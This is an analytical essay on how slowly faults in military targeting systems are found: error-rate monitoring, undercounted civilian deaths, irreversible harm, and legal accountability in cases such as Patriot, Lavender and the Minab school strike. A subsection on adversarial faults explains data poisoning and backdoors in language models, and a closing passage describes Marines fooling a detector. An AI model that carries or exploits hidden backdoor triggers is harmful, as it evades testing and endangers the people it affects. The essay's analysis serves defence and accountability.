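The Vincennes shootdown is also evidence for normal accidents. By one reconstruction, Aegis changed the airliner's track number, and the old number went to a US Navy aircraft landing elsewhere. Crew members who asked about the old number would have heard that the aircraft was descending. Some accounts call this a freak occurrence. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen the danger of changing a number automatically and at least added an alert. This is persuasive, although the right alert is much easier to think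 of after the accident.

The two theories also lead to different expectations about discovery delay. If accidents come from unforeseen interactions, most of the delay should come before anyone notices the fault. If they come from the way the military buys software, people should often know about the fault while it remains in place. The table at the start of this section favours Ding, but not in every case:

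- The Tornado fits his account well, since tests had already revealed that the Patriot misclassified objects. He accepts that the F/A-18 is closer to a normal accident, because several radars following the same aircraft could create a false missile track.
- Dhahran fits less well than he suggests. He argues that better Army organisation could not have prevented the failure. But the Army could have told crews to restart their batteries every eight hours, which needed no new software.
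- Minab is a poor example of a normal accident. Nothing about a building that stood still for ten years was tightly coupled, and there was plenty of time to correct the entry. Buying tools that couldn't exchange data is the sort of failure Ding describes, but staff also neglected the entry, which is closer to what the high-reliability school studies.

Ding's evidence is limited because all four of his main cases are American, and the only success among them, Kessel Run, covers a single 17-day operation. He also says continuous updates may not suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

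Neither theory explains Lavender well. According to the officers, the army found the error rate within weeks and chose to accept it, and closer contact between developers and users would not have changed that decision.

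## How many strikes pass before a fault shows in the figures

An army that accepts a known error rate, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender's 10%, still needs to find out if the rate rises. To do so, it needs verified outcomes, meaning strikes after which someone has established who or what the weapon hit. The invented example below shows roughly how many verified outcomes it takes to detect a rise, and how many people could die while staff collect them.

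### A test for a rising error rate

Suppose commanders assume that 10% of a system's targets are wrong, but a fault has raised the true rate to 20%. Staff verify a random share of strikes and run a sequential test, updating it after each outcome instead of waiting for a fixed sample.

The test keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each wrongful strike doubles the score, because a wrongful strike is twice as likely at an error rate of 20% as at 10%. Each correct strike multiplies the score by 8/9, because a correct strike has an 80% chance at the higher error rate and a 90% chance at the lower one. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches 100.

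If the true rate is still 10%, the score stays the same on average, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. The score then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 and raising a false alarm. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for a related test. The guarantee holds however long the test runs, as long as the true rate never exceeds the assumed one and nobody is attacking the system.

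At a true rate of 20%, the score tends to climb. Each outcome raises its natural logarithm by an average of

$$0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} + 0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} \approx 0.0444.$$

Statisticians call this number the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how quickly data can distinguish one rate from another. The alarm sounds when the logarithm reaches ln(100), so the number of verified outcomes needed is about

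$$m \approx \frac{\ln 100}{0.0444} \approx 104.$$

This is an average, and roughly one time in ten the alarm would take more than 200 outcomes.

It is also a favourable case, because it assumes that the test starts when the fault does. Nobody knows that date in advance, so a real monitor has to reset its score whenever it falls below 1. With resets, a threshold of 100 guarantees only that false alarms will be at least 100 outcomes apart on average, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Raising the threshold to 10,000 makes false alarms much rarer but doubles the wait to about 207 outcomes. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on AI agents, uses the statistician Gary Lorden's 1971 result that no monitor with equally rare false alarms can do substantially better in the worst case. If an army instead wants at most a 1% chance of any false alarm over the monitor's whole life, the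 expected delay has to grow the later the fault appears, as *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves.

Detection can also be delayed because the test was designed for a larger change than the one that occurred. If the true rate has risen only to 15%, a test designed to detect 20% needs about 1,190 outcomes, while one designed for 15% would need 376. If the true rate is below about 14.5%, the logarithm of the 20% test's score falls on average, and the alarm may never sound. *Many Steps into One* gives a more extreme example, in which a monitor designed to detect a jump from 5% to 95% failures has an infinite average delay when the rate rises only to 25%.

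### Wrongful strikes before the correction

If staff verify 5% of strikes, 104 verified outcomes take 104/0.05 = 2,080 strikes. More strikes follow while staff verify the outcomes, report the problem and fix it. Call the share verified $q$, the strikes per day $\lambda$, and the days to verify, report and fix $d$. The army then carries out $m/q + \lambda d$ strikes before the correction. If $p_0$ is the assumed error rate and $p_1$ the true one, the excess of wrongful strikes is

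$$E = (p_1 - p_0)\left(\frac{m}{q} + \lambda d\right).$$

With 100 strikes a day and a delay of 30 days, the fault would cause 0.1 × (2,080 + 3,000) = 508 extra wrongful strikes. The army would also have carried out the 508 it had accepted in advance, for a total of 1,016. The number of dead could be much higher, since one strike can kill a whole family.

| Conditions | Strikes before correction | Excess wrongful strikes |
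|---|---|---|
| 100 strikes a day, 5% verified, 30 days | 5,080 | 508 |
| Same, but 1% verified | 13,400 | 1,340 |
| Same, but 50% verified | 3,208 | 321 |
| Same, but 7 days instead of 30 | 2,780 | 278 |
| 340 strikes a day, 5% verified, 30 days | 12,280 | 1,228 |
| 340 strikes a day, 5 strikes verified a day, 30 days | 17,272 | 1,727 |

At 100 strikes a day, verifying ten times as many strikes reduces the excess by only 37%, because it doesn't reduce the 3,000 strikes carried out during the 30 days it takes to act. Cutting the 30 days to seven reduces the excess by 45%. In a slow campaign of ten strikes a day, verifying more strikes helps more than acting sooner. Verifying half of the strikes cuts the excess from 238 to 51, while acting within seven days cuts it only to 215.

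A faster campaign collects its evidence sooner. At 340 strikes a day, about the average pace in the first weeks of the war on Iran, staff would have their 104 outcomes after about six days instead of 21. The army would then carry out another 10,200 strikes during the 30-day delay, so it would correct the fault sooner but after more wrongful strikes. Speed affects the total number of wrongful strikes unless $d$ is zero.

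Even this assumes that the share of strikes verified stays at 5%. More likely, the same few people have more strikes to check. If they can verify only five a day, the share falls to 1.5% at the faster pace, and the excess grows in proportion to the number of strikes.

Thirty days is not a pessimistic assumption. A Pentagon review of three strikes in April 2025 became public in August 2026, about 16 months later (Associated Press, 2026). The whole bombing campaign had lasted 52 days. CENTCOM may have reached its conclusions earlier, since *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* (Office of Senator Jack Reed) says the Pentagon held the report back for months. The case shows how slowly such findings can emerge, but the deaths in the deadliest strike aren't evidence of a machine error, because it hit a fuel port the military had meant to attack.

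### When reviewers miss half of the errors

The arithmetic so far assumes that verification is always right. Suppose instead that reviewers recognise only half of wrongful strikes and record the others as correct. If 20% of strikes are wrongful, the recorded rate will be only 10%, which is what commanders expect, so they will see no sign of a problem. Verifying more strikes in the same way will only make the army more confident in the wrong number.

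Smaller gaps in recognition also greatly delay detection. If reviewers recognise three quarters of wrongful strikes, a true rate of 20% appears as 15%, and the test needs about 1,190 verified outcomes instead of 104. If 5% of strikes are verified, reaching that number takes nearly 24,000 strikes. If reviewers recognise only a tenth of wrongful strikes, the recorded rate would be 10% even if every strike were wrongful.

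A constant bias is less harmful if it was already present when the army measured its starting rate. Reviewers who always miss half the errors would have recorded 5% before the fault and 10% after it, and a test designed for that change would need about 223 outcomes. The test fails when the army uses careful checks to measure the starting rate but hurried ones to monitor the system afterward. This is plausible because an army has more time for checks before it approves a system than during a campaign.

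### Evidence that armed forces undercount civilian deaths

Most of the evidence on what reviewers miss concerns civilian deaths rather than wrongful strikes. These differ because an attack on a real command post can also kill the family next door. But a reviewer who misses civilian deaths is unlikely to notice that the target itself was civilian.

*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study that Congress required, cites an analysis of US operations in Afghanistan in 2010. In 19 of 21 cases, damage assessments based on aerial video had missed civilian casualties that ground investigations later found. All 21 cases had been investigated on the ground, so they aren't a random sample of strikes. If reviewers recognised wrongful strikes at the same rate, 2 in 21, a true error rate of 20% would be recorded as about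 2%.

Investigators often rely on the view from the air. CIVIC's *In Search of Answers* examined 228 US military investigations of possible civilian casualties, and The Intercept (2020) reports that investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in only 21.5% of them. US and Iraqi forces watched a building in Mosul closely before a strike in March 2017 but said they hadn't known civilians were sheltering inside. The bodies on the lower floors were found only through a site visit.

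Outside organisations have repeatedly counted far more civilian deaths than the US military has. The Syrian and Afghan figures below come from McNerney and colleagues, the Raqqa figures from The World's *Pentagon’s civilian death count was off by a factor of 10* (2019), and the outside count for Yemen from The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

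| Campaign | US military count | Outside count |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of Raqqa, Syria | 162 | More than 1,600 |
| Syria, 2019 | 21 | 490 to 1,118 |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 | 559 |
| Yemen, 2025 | 153 | At least 224 |

Outside counts can also be wrong, because some organisations rely heavily on local news and social media, and none has the military's records of where it struck. But even the lowest outside figure for Syria in 2019 is 23 times the official one, which is hard to explain as exaggeration. The gap for Yemen is much smaller, although the Pentagon's figure covers only three strikes. Because the gap varies so much, an army can't correct its error rate by multiplying it by a fixed number.

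The military also depends on outsiders to identify many of the civilian casualties it counts. A 2018 Pentagon review cited by McNerney and colleagues found that external reports accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties the department identified from 2015 to 2017. In a country where reporters and aid workers can't move freely, fewer of these reports may arrive just when strikes increase.

The United States has since reduced its capacity to look for civilian harm. The Pentagon's civilian-protection centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, and CENTCOM's team from ten to one, according to The Intercept. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that officials had ended funding for a civilian-harm data platform that had been on track for first use in October 2025.

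In May 2026 CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions", as Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported. When a senator asked about The New York Times' finding of damage to 22 schools and 17 medical facilities, Cooper said there was no way to corroborate it. The following week, according to Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*, he said his staff had checked all 39 incidents over a weekend and found that only the Minab school matched a US strike and that the others had not involved American munitions.

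He may be right about those 38 incidents, since Israel was bombing Iran too. But matching reports against a list of US strikes shows only whether American forces attacked a place, not whether they had classified it correctly. Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026) reports that US missiles also killed 21 civilians in a residential area of Lamerd on the first day of the war. It cites a count of 1,701 civilian deaths that the Human Rights Activists News Agency published in April. A single investigation can't give a meaningful error rate for a campaign of this size.

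### One-sided feedback

Reviewers often judge a strike with the same information that led to it. McNerney and colleagues found that officials didn't consult outside sources enough before rejecting a claim of harm. Inkstick, a foreign-policy magazine, goes further and argues that the Pentagon long relied only on its own classified reports to decide who had been harmed, so the information used to choose a site also determined the status of the dead. That overstates the problem, since the department identified many casualties from outside reports.

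As a result, feedback can confirm the original classification but seldom contradict it. If a database lists a house as a command post, a reviewer who consults the same database will record the people inside as fighters. The review then adds an apparently correct outcome to the figures without testing the classification. People can also misread new evidence to fit the original classification. In the Pentagon files that The New York Times examined, military personnel mistook civilian rescuers hurrying to a freshly bombed site for Islamic State fighters.

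An army gets feedback on a targeting system mainly from the people and places it attacks. Checking those strikes can reveal civilians whom the system wrongly flagged, but not fighters whom it wrongly cleared. If the army has recorded some civilians as fighters and developers use those records as training examples, the next version can repeat the old version's mistakes.

The treatment of unidentified bodies can hide an error rate entirely. Imagine that a system selects 100 men and strikes kill them all. Investigators identify 60, of whom 48 were fighters and 12 were civilians, and can't establish who the other 40 were. The error rate then depends on a bookkeeping rule:

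- If the army counts the unidentified men as fighters, the rate is 12 out of 100, or 12%.
- If it leaves them out, the rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%.
- If it counts them as civilians, the rate is 52 out of 100, or 52%.

At a rate of 12%, the sequential test would on average move away from its alarm. Leaving out the unidentified men is better, but it works only if they resemble the men investigators identified. They may well differ, since an army is more likely to have files on fighters than on civilians. The true rate would then be above 20%.

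Some evidence suggests that armies have used favourable counting rules. Connecting Vets' *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover*, an investigation of the US drone campaign in Afghanistan, describes adult men who were killed by accident because they were nearby, and whom the military didn't record as civilian casualties. CENTCOM didn't answer the outlet's questions. Leaving out a whole category of deaths has a similar effect. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's civilian death count for 2025 excluded everyone killed in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

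A count of the dead in Gaza uses the opposite rule, treating everyone not listed as a fighter as a civilian. According to Arab News' *Gaza civilian death toll could be as high as 83%*, an Israeli military database listed 8,900 named fighters as killed or "probably dead" by May 2025, when the total death toll was at least 53,000. The other 83% of the dead are counted as civilians. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* presents this share as a minimum, while Arab News presents it as a maximum. The true share could be higher or lower, because some dead civilians may be missing from the total and some dead fighters may be missing from the database. If another 5,000 of the dead were fighters missing from the database, the civilian share would be 74%.

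The database is better evidence than a broad claim about fighters killed, because intelligence supports each name the army is sure about. A retired Israeli general quoted by Arab News said there was "absolutely no connection" between the announced numbers and what was happening. But the 83% can't be used as Lavender's error rate, because it includes the families and neighbours of correctly identified militants.

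### Rare faults

Some faults affect so few strikes that even a perfect count wouldn't show them in the average. Suppose a fault appears in one case out of 1,000. The chance of not seeing it in $n$ independent trials is $0.999^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, testers need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

trials. One appearance may not be enough either, because testers could dismiss it as a fluke.

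Once the system is in use, only verified strikes count as trials. If staff verify 5% of 13,000 strikes, they know the outcomes of 650. The fault would probably have caused about 13 wrongful strikes by then, but the chance that the 650 include even one of them is only 48%.

A monitor of the overall error rate would do far worse. The fault would raise the rate from 10% to 10.1%, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would need more than 800,000 verified outcomes to detect the increase. To find such a fault, somebody has to examine an individual strike and work out why it went wrong. The entry for the school in Minab was a fault of this kind, since one wrong record among thousands of targets hardly changes any percentage.

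The figure of 3,000 also assumes no distribution shift. If a model fails only in snow, 3,000 summer trials reveal nothing.

### Faults planted by an adversary

An adversary who can tamper with a model's training data may be able to plant a fault, which is called data poisoning. The fault may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. Without that signal, the model works normally and passes its tests.

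*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so a bigger training set gave little protection by itself. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for very large models.

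A planted fault can appear in far fewer than one in 1,000 test cases, because the adversary chooses the signal that triggers it and can pick one that testers are very unlikely to try. Three million trials without the signal provide no more evidence about the backdoor than 3,000 do. In a war, the adversary could decide when the signal appears, so the fault could go from never occurring to occurring many times in one day. Statistical tests that assume random, independent errors offer little protection against this.

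The experiments involved language models, not weapons, and the number 250 may not apply to image-recognition models trained on sensor data. They show that this kind of tampering is possible, but not that anyone has done it to a weapon in service. The published accounts of the Patriot, Lavender and Minab cases attribute the errors to ordinary causes such as rounding, broad criteria, loose labels and old records.

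## Why finding the fault late does not undo the harm

Correcting a fault protects only people whom the fault has not yet harmed. The Patriot software that reached Dhahran on 26 February 1991 corrected the clock error, but the 28 soldiers had died the evening before. Armies can reverse some other consequences of a fault, at least in part. How much they can reverse affects how long they should test a system before using it, and what a court can achieve afterward.

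### Four kinds of irreversible harm

Deaths are the clearest case of harm that cannot be undone. Money can pay for an injured child's treatment, but it cannot help the 157 people Airwars named as dead at Minab. Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026) reports that survivors and bereaved families described the attack at a first civil court hearing in Tehran about nine months later.

Evidence also disappears. American commanders left their data recorders off in 1991, so nobody can now establish how many Scuds the Patriots destroyed. Evidence of human errors disappears too. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes the 2019 US strike at Baghuz, Syria, where the unit that ordered the bombing also assessed the civilian casualties. The public learned of the strike two years later. Central Command then acknowledged four dead civilians and 16 dead fighters, and did not classify another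 60 dead as civilians. By then, it was much harder to find out who those 60 people had been. Unlike a death, the loss of evidence is often easy to prevent, because someone only has to save the recordings.

Decisions can rest on an error that nobody has found yet. Pleased with the Patriot's supposed success in 1991, the Army relied more on the system's automatic mode. By Hawley's account, that mode later killed Lieutenant Nathan White. Revising the success rate in 1992 did not make the Army rely on it less.

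The danger with learned models is retraining on records that list wrongly killed civilians as fighters. Correcting those records later won't change what the model has learned, so developers would have to find every false label and train it again. There is no publicly documented case of a targeting model that learned from its own wrongful strikes. Lavender comes closest, since its training data reportedly counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, but people had applied those labels.

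Retaliation is the hardest of the four to document. No published account of the six cases traces a retaliatory attack to a machine error. Iran named its negotiating team "Minab 168", so the deaths clearly affected the politics of the war, but the two countries were already fighting, and nobody can say which later attacks would not have happened without the deaths. The closest example is from 2003, when an F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery, though investigators never established that a fault had caused the radar to lock on.

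### Testing first or learning from use

Suppose an army is considering a new targeting system for two six-month periods. The system brings a benefit of 10 per period compared with the army's existing method. There is a 20% chance that it contains a fault, which does harm of 40 per period while the system is in use. The army can start using the system at once, or spend the first period on a test that would certainly reveal any fault. Once it finds a fault, it stops using the system.

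A faulty system still brings its benefit of 10, so the net loss is 30 per period.

| Choice | If the system is sound (80%) | If it is faulty (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it, fault never found | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| Use it, fault found after one period | 20 | −30 | 10 |
| Test for one period, then use it if sound | 10 | 0 | 8 |

An army that would find the fault after six months of use should start at once, because 10 is more than 8. An army that would never find it should test first. If the discovery delay is $D$ periods, immediate use is worth

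$$0.8 \times 20 - 0.2 \times 30 \times D = 16 - 6D.$$

This falls below 8, the value of testing, when $D$ exceeds 4/3 periods, or eight months. The same ratio holds for shorter tests, so a one-week test is worthwhile if the fault would otherwise last more than about nine days. If the chance of a fault is only 2%, the one-week test is worthwhile only if the delay would be longer than about 16 weeks.

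The example depends on the harm being permanent. If the army could recover the full 40 when it found the fault, using the system and finding the fault after one period would be worth 18, and it would have no reason to test first.

Economists have analyzed this kind of problem in environmental policy. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers decisions such as whether to develop wild land whose future value is uncertain. An owner who waits can still build later, but one who builds can't restore the land after learning that it was precious. The economist Claude Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" that year. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the numerical example, this value is 6, because waiting one period and testing is worth 8, while waiting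 and learning nothing is worth 2.

Waiting is not always better for an army. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But some faults in targeting systems show up only in use. In the example, learning from use is also worth 6 (10 minus 4), and the army gets an average benefit of 2 from the first period too. Testing first is therefore better only if the army learns too little, or too slowly, from use.

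In most of the six cases, the armed forces learned very little from using the systems. Officers who used Lavender said the army stopped assessing strikes on junior militants. In Ukraine, many drones destroy the evidence on impact. Even a poor test is worthwhile in such conditions. If nobody would ever find the fault while using the system, a one-period test that catches it just over a third of the time is better than starting at once.

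### Objections to the argument

Deaths caused by human error are just as irreversible. In 2015 a US aircraft killed 42 staff and patients at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. An American general told the Senate that the hospital had been "mistakenly struck". Irreversibility alone is therefore not a reason to prefer people to machines. The example already accounts for this because it compares the new system with the existing method, including that method's mistakes. If people do the job badly, the benefit of the new system is higher than 10. The argument for testing also applies to a new procedure for human analysts. Hathaway and Khan drew on the US military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found that many "mistakes" came from predictable failures in the way the military worked.

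Withholding an accurate system can also lead to deaths. If the benefit in the example were 15 instead of 10, starting at once would be worth 14 even if nobody ever found the fault, while testing would be worth 12. Starting at once is the better choice when the benefit is above about 13.3. This argument can be decisive when there is evidence of the benefit, as there was for the Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles in 2003. Nobody has published comparable evidence that Lavender or Maven saved lives. The harm from waiting also depends on the target. It is high for an incoming missile and close to zero for a building that has stood in the same place for a decade.

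The most fundamental objection is that nobody should weigh lives in this way. A civilian listed by mistake never agreed to the risk and gets none of the benefit, which goes mostly to the army's own side. The law of war partly reflects this view. It forbids commanders to attack civilians deliberately, whatever the military advantage, but lets them weigh incidental civilian deaths against the advantage of attacking a lawful target.

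As the objection says, no such calculation can make it acceptable to kill people on a list known to be 10% wrong. But the example supports a more limited point, that delay matters even to someone willing to weigh lives. Anyone who gives wrongful deaths more weight has a stronger reason to test. If the harm from the fault were counted as 100 per period instead of 40, testing would be better unless the fault was found in less than half a period. People who reject all weighing need a different rule, such as attacking only after someone has confirmed who or what the target is. Even that rule leaves some risk, since people sometimes confirm the wrong target.

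### State responsibility and payments to victims

A state is responsible to other states when its armed forces breach international law. In *The Iranian School Strike*, Rona (2026) lists three forms of reparation: restitution, which restores the earlier situation; compensation, or money for the loss; and satisfaction, such as a formal apology. A state can rebuild a school as restitution, but it can't bring back the pupils. Human Rights Watch's statement on Minab, *Iran*, adds that a government that violates the laws of war owes full reparation, including rehabilitation for victims.

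State responsibility suits hidden faults better than criminal law does, because it does not require proof that a particular officer knew the building was a school. The analyst who recorded the change, the staff who maintained the database and the commanders who ordered the attack all acted for the United States.

Finding a court that can hear the claim is difficult. Rona names the International Court of Justice and several UN bodies, but each would first need jurisdiction, and he thinks both criminal and state accountability for Minab are unlikely. The families in Tehran may win a judgment, but they would probably struggle to make the United States pay.

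Governments often make ex gratia payments instead, voluntarily and without admitting fault. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States announced such payments to the victims' families. It still maintained that it had acted lawfully in self-defence and that Iran was ultimately responsible, according to the US District Court for the Central District of California in *Nejad v. United States* (1989). Kumar (2026) objects in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that these payments don't try to meet the international standard for reparation.

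Condolence payments are practical for families, who don't have to prove a violation to receive them. But a military that pays without explaining what went wrong has less reason to look for a fault.

### Was the attack on the school in Minab a war crime?

Lawyers who analysed the attack in March and April 2026 mostly agreed that it had probably broken the law of war. They disagreed about whether it was a crime.

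The strongest case for a violation rests on the rule of precaution, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States hasn't ratified the 1977 treaty that contains this rule but accepts the rule as customary law. Rona thinks the attack almost certainly violated it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that the attack also violated the rule of distinction, because a target must actually be military. Rona doubts this, assuming that the attackers sincerely believed the building belonged to the base. The United States accepts a good-faith mistake as a defence only if the mistake was reasonable, so both arguments depend on how carefully people checked the target.

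Boothby (2026), a retired Royal Air Force legal officer, also blames Iran in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*. He considers putting a school so close to a military compound an apparent "clear breach" of Iran's duty to protect its own civilians. This may be correct, but the attackers still had to check the target, and Boothby doesn't suggest otherwise. He notes that planners had every opportunity during the long build-up to the war to choose the first day's targets with the greatest care.

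A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, and a hidden fault makes this hard to prove because the person who approves the attack may believe the incorrect record. Nothing published shows that anyone who knew about the school in Minab also had authority over the attack.

How much this matters depends on the standard of proof for intent:

- **Intent and knowledge.** The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires both. Just Security concludes that an error caused by old data falls well short of this, even if someone should have known better.
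- **Recklessness.** Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, argues that knowingly taking an excessive risk can be enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that someone who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". The US military generally reads "willfully" as deliberately. More than 100 international law experts based in the United States said in April that the Minab attack could be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless.
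- **Negligence.** Under US military law, a service member who negligently fails to perform a known duty is guilty of dereliction. Just Security considers this the most realistic charge.

Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), takes the strongest position. Bo says failing to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo finds it hard to argue that those responsible for the Minab strike neither intended an unlawful attack nor consciously accepted the risk of one. Nothing published shows that anyone wanted to hit a school, so the claim about intent goes too far. The claim about risk is more plausible, and it became stronger after Bo made it.

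All these analyses appeared before CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old Iranian target data. If the report is accurate, somebody knew that the data might be wrong and went ahead anyway, which is much closer to recklessness than to an honest belief in a bad record. The defence would point out that the warnings were general and didn't mention a school. Prosecutors could answer that the building could not move, so there was little military reason to take the risk. They would still have to show who bypassed the warning for this target.

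A charge of dereliction has a similar problem. It requires a particular person who had a particular duty, and it is still unclear whether the DIA or CENTCOM was responsible for the entry. The charge also applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian analyst or a defence secretary.

Several missiles hit the compound, and after the first one the school began calling parents to collect their children. Just Security asks whether anyone in the chain of command learned this before releasing another missile. If so, that person could no longer rely on the old database entry, which could change the analysis for part of the attack. If the missiles were all programmed in advance, the question would be why nobody had planned a pause to check.

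Rona argues that the attack was a crime under the US War Crimes Act even if the attackers didn't intend to hit a school. The act incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare, as far as possible, buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. The rule doesn't list schools, but Rona thinks including them isn't a stretch. Just Security reads the act more narrowly, as covering murder, mutilation and intentional serious injury. A court might well be reluctant to convict someone based on Rona's broad reading of a list written in 1907.

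Late discovery wouldn't necessarily prevent a prosecution. Rona notes that the act allows the death penalty when a war crime causes death, so there is no time limit and a future administration could bring charges. The International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction, because neither country has joined it, but some other states can prosecute foreigners for war crimes committed abroad.

Any prosecutor would need to know who saw which warning and when. The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry may contain the answer. Lawmakers say CENTCOM received the first version in April and held on to it, according to a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent.

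Boothby says that investigators must judge decisions by the information available at the time, so a fault discovered later can't make an earlier honest approval a crime. The discovery does matter for the next attack, because an officer who has been told about a fault can't plead ignorance again. This gives armies an awkward incentive not to measure their error rates, since the results would be evidence of what their commanders knew, and an army that never checks can say it didn't know.

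The duty to verify targets weakens that excuse. Bo argues that military planners can set targeting platforms to flag old data, and that failing to do so would itself violate the duty to take precautions. Hathaway and Khan doubt that prosecuting more individuals would reduce errors caused by faulty systems. They would put more weight on the state's obligation to correct those errors, but they leave open whether states have a legal duty to find and fix errors in military AI.

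### Why it is hard to sue the manufacturer

Regulators, customers and courts can all punish carmakers that don't correct dangerous software. Rona argues that developers of military AI face few such pressures, which encourages them to build systems that err on the side of finding targets. Lawsuits could add some pressure. US law protects the government against claims arising from combat in wartime, so victims' families have also tried suing its suppliers.

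Nathan White's widow, Akiko, sued Raytheon over the Patriot that killed him. She alleged that the system misidentified friendly aircraft with "alarming frequency" and that the company had known this before the war. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts ended the case in *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008).

Raytheon first argued that the case was a political question, which the President and the military should decide instead of a judge. The court rejected this in December 2007 and let the two sides begin gathering evidence. White's family asked to question three current or former Army officers with first-hand knowledge of the incident. In September 2008 the Secretary of the Army asserted the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court to protect national security. His claim covered the main things the family needed to know about: the software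 that classifies targets, the system for recognising friendly aircraft and the battery's rules of engagement.

Raytheon said it needed the same secret material to defend itself. It wanted to show that the Army had known about the Patriot's limits and accepted them. Daniel Kirby, a Raytheon executive and former Army officer, had declared that the Army knew of documented cases in which the Patriot mistook friendly vehicles for enemy targets. The company also blamed military decisions on the day. It cited a letter in which a Navy commander wrote that a radar aircraft was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly, and that the crew could have ordered the missile to destroy itself at any time before it hit.

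The Army's knowledge mattered because of the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court established in 1988. A manufacturer isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that the manufacturer knew about and the government didn't. Raytheon therefore had nothing to warn the Army about if the Army already knew about a fault, or if nobody did. As long as the equipment met approved specifications, a family's best hope is to show that the company knew of a danger and hid it from the Army.

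On 17 December 2008 Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the family's lawsuit. He accepted that they could make an initial case from public information, but saw "no practical means" for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without revealing state secrets. The dismissal therefore didn't decide whether the Patriot was defective, and it ended one of the few procedures in which outsiders could have questioned the people who knew about the fault.

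Other families have met the same obstacles. Relatives of four passengers on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and 12 companies that had supplied the Vincennes or its equipment, including the Aegis combat system. In 1989 the court held that judges had no standards for deciding whether a crew had taken reasonable care in combat. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 1993), a case over Marines killed by an allegedly defective Maverick missile, the manufacturer invoked the political question doctrine, the state secrets privilege and the government contractor defense.

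The US Supreme Court narrowed that special protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* in April 2026. The case concerned a soldier injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a military contractor that, according to the Army, had failed to supervise him properly. The court ruled six to three that contractors aren't protected when they do something the government neither ordered nor authorised.

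The ruling kept the 1988 test for design defects, but it repeated an example from that decision that could matter for learned models. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling power, the manufacturer can be liable for leaving out a safety feature. Similarly, if the Pentagon specifies only how accurate an image-recognition model must be, a developer that trains it on poor data may find it harder to claim that the government approved the defect. A court could still dismiss such a case under the state secrets privilege, which ended the White family's case and was not at issue in *Hencely*.

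## What would bring faults to light sooner

Lawsuits come years after a wrongful strike, if families can bring them at all, so armed forces that want to find faults sooner have to rely mostly on their own efforts. The right measure depends on which stage of discovery takes longest. More testing would probably not have helped the school in Minab, because an analyst had already noticed the change, and linking databases would not have helped at Dhahran.

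### Noticing the fault

Tests find more faults when they copy the way people will use a system, including ways its designers didn't intend. Before Dhahran, such a test would have meant running a Patriot battery for 100 hours, or about four days, and then checking whether it could still track a fast target.

Testers can also ask people to try to defeat the system. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines tried to get past a program trained to detect Marines. A few turned somersaults, others crept up beneath a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree. The program missed them all. Ordinary test pictures would probably not have revealed this weakness.

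Testers have to start again whenever a learned model changes. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, want independent laboratories to compare each new version with human analysts on classified data, as an Army corps did with Maven in 2024. They also want experiments on how carefully operators check results at wartime speed. If a model changes every three months and a full test takes six weeks, each version is nearly halfway to being replaced before anyone can use it. Rerunning a fixed set of old cases takes only a night, but it catches only the kinds of error that testers have already thought of.

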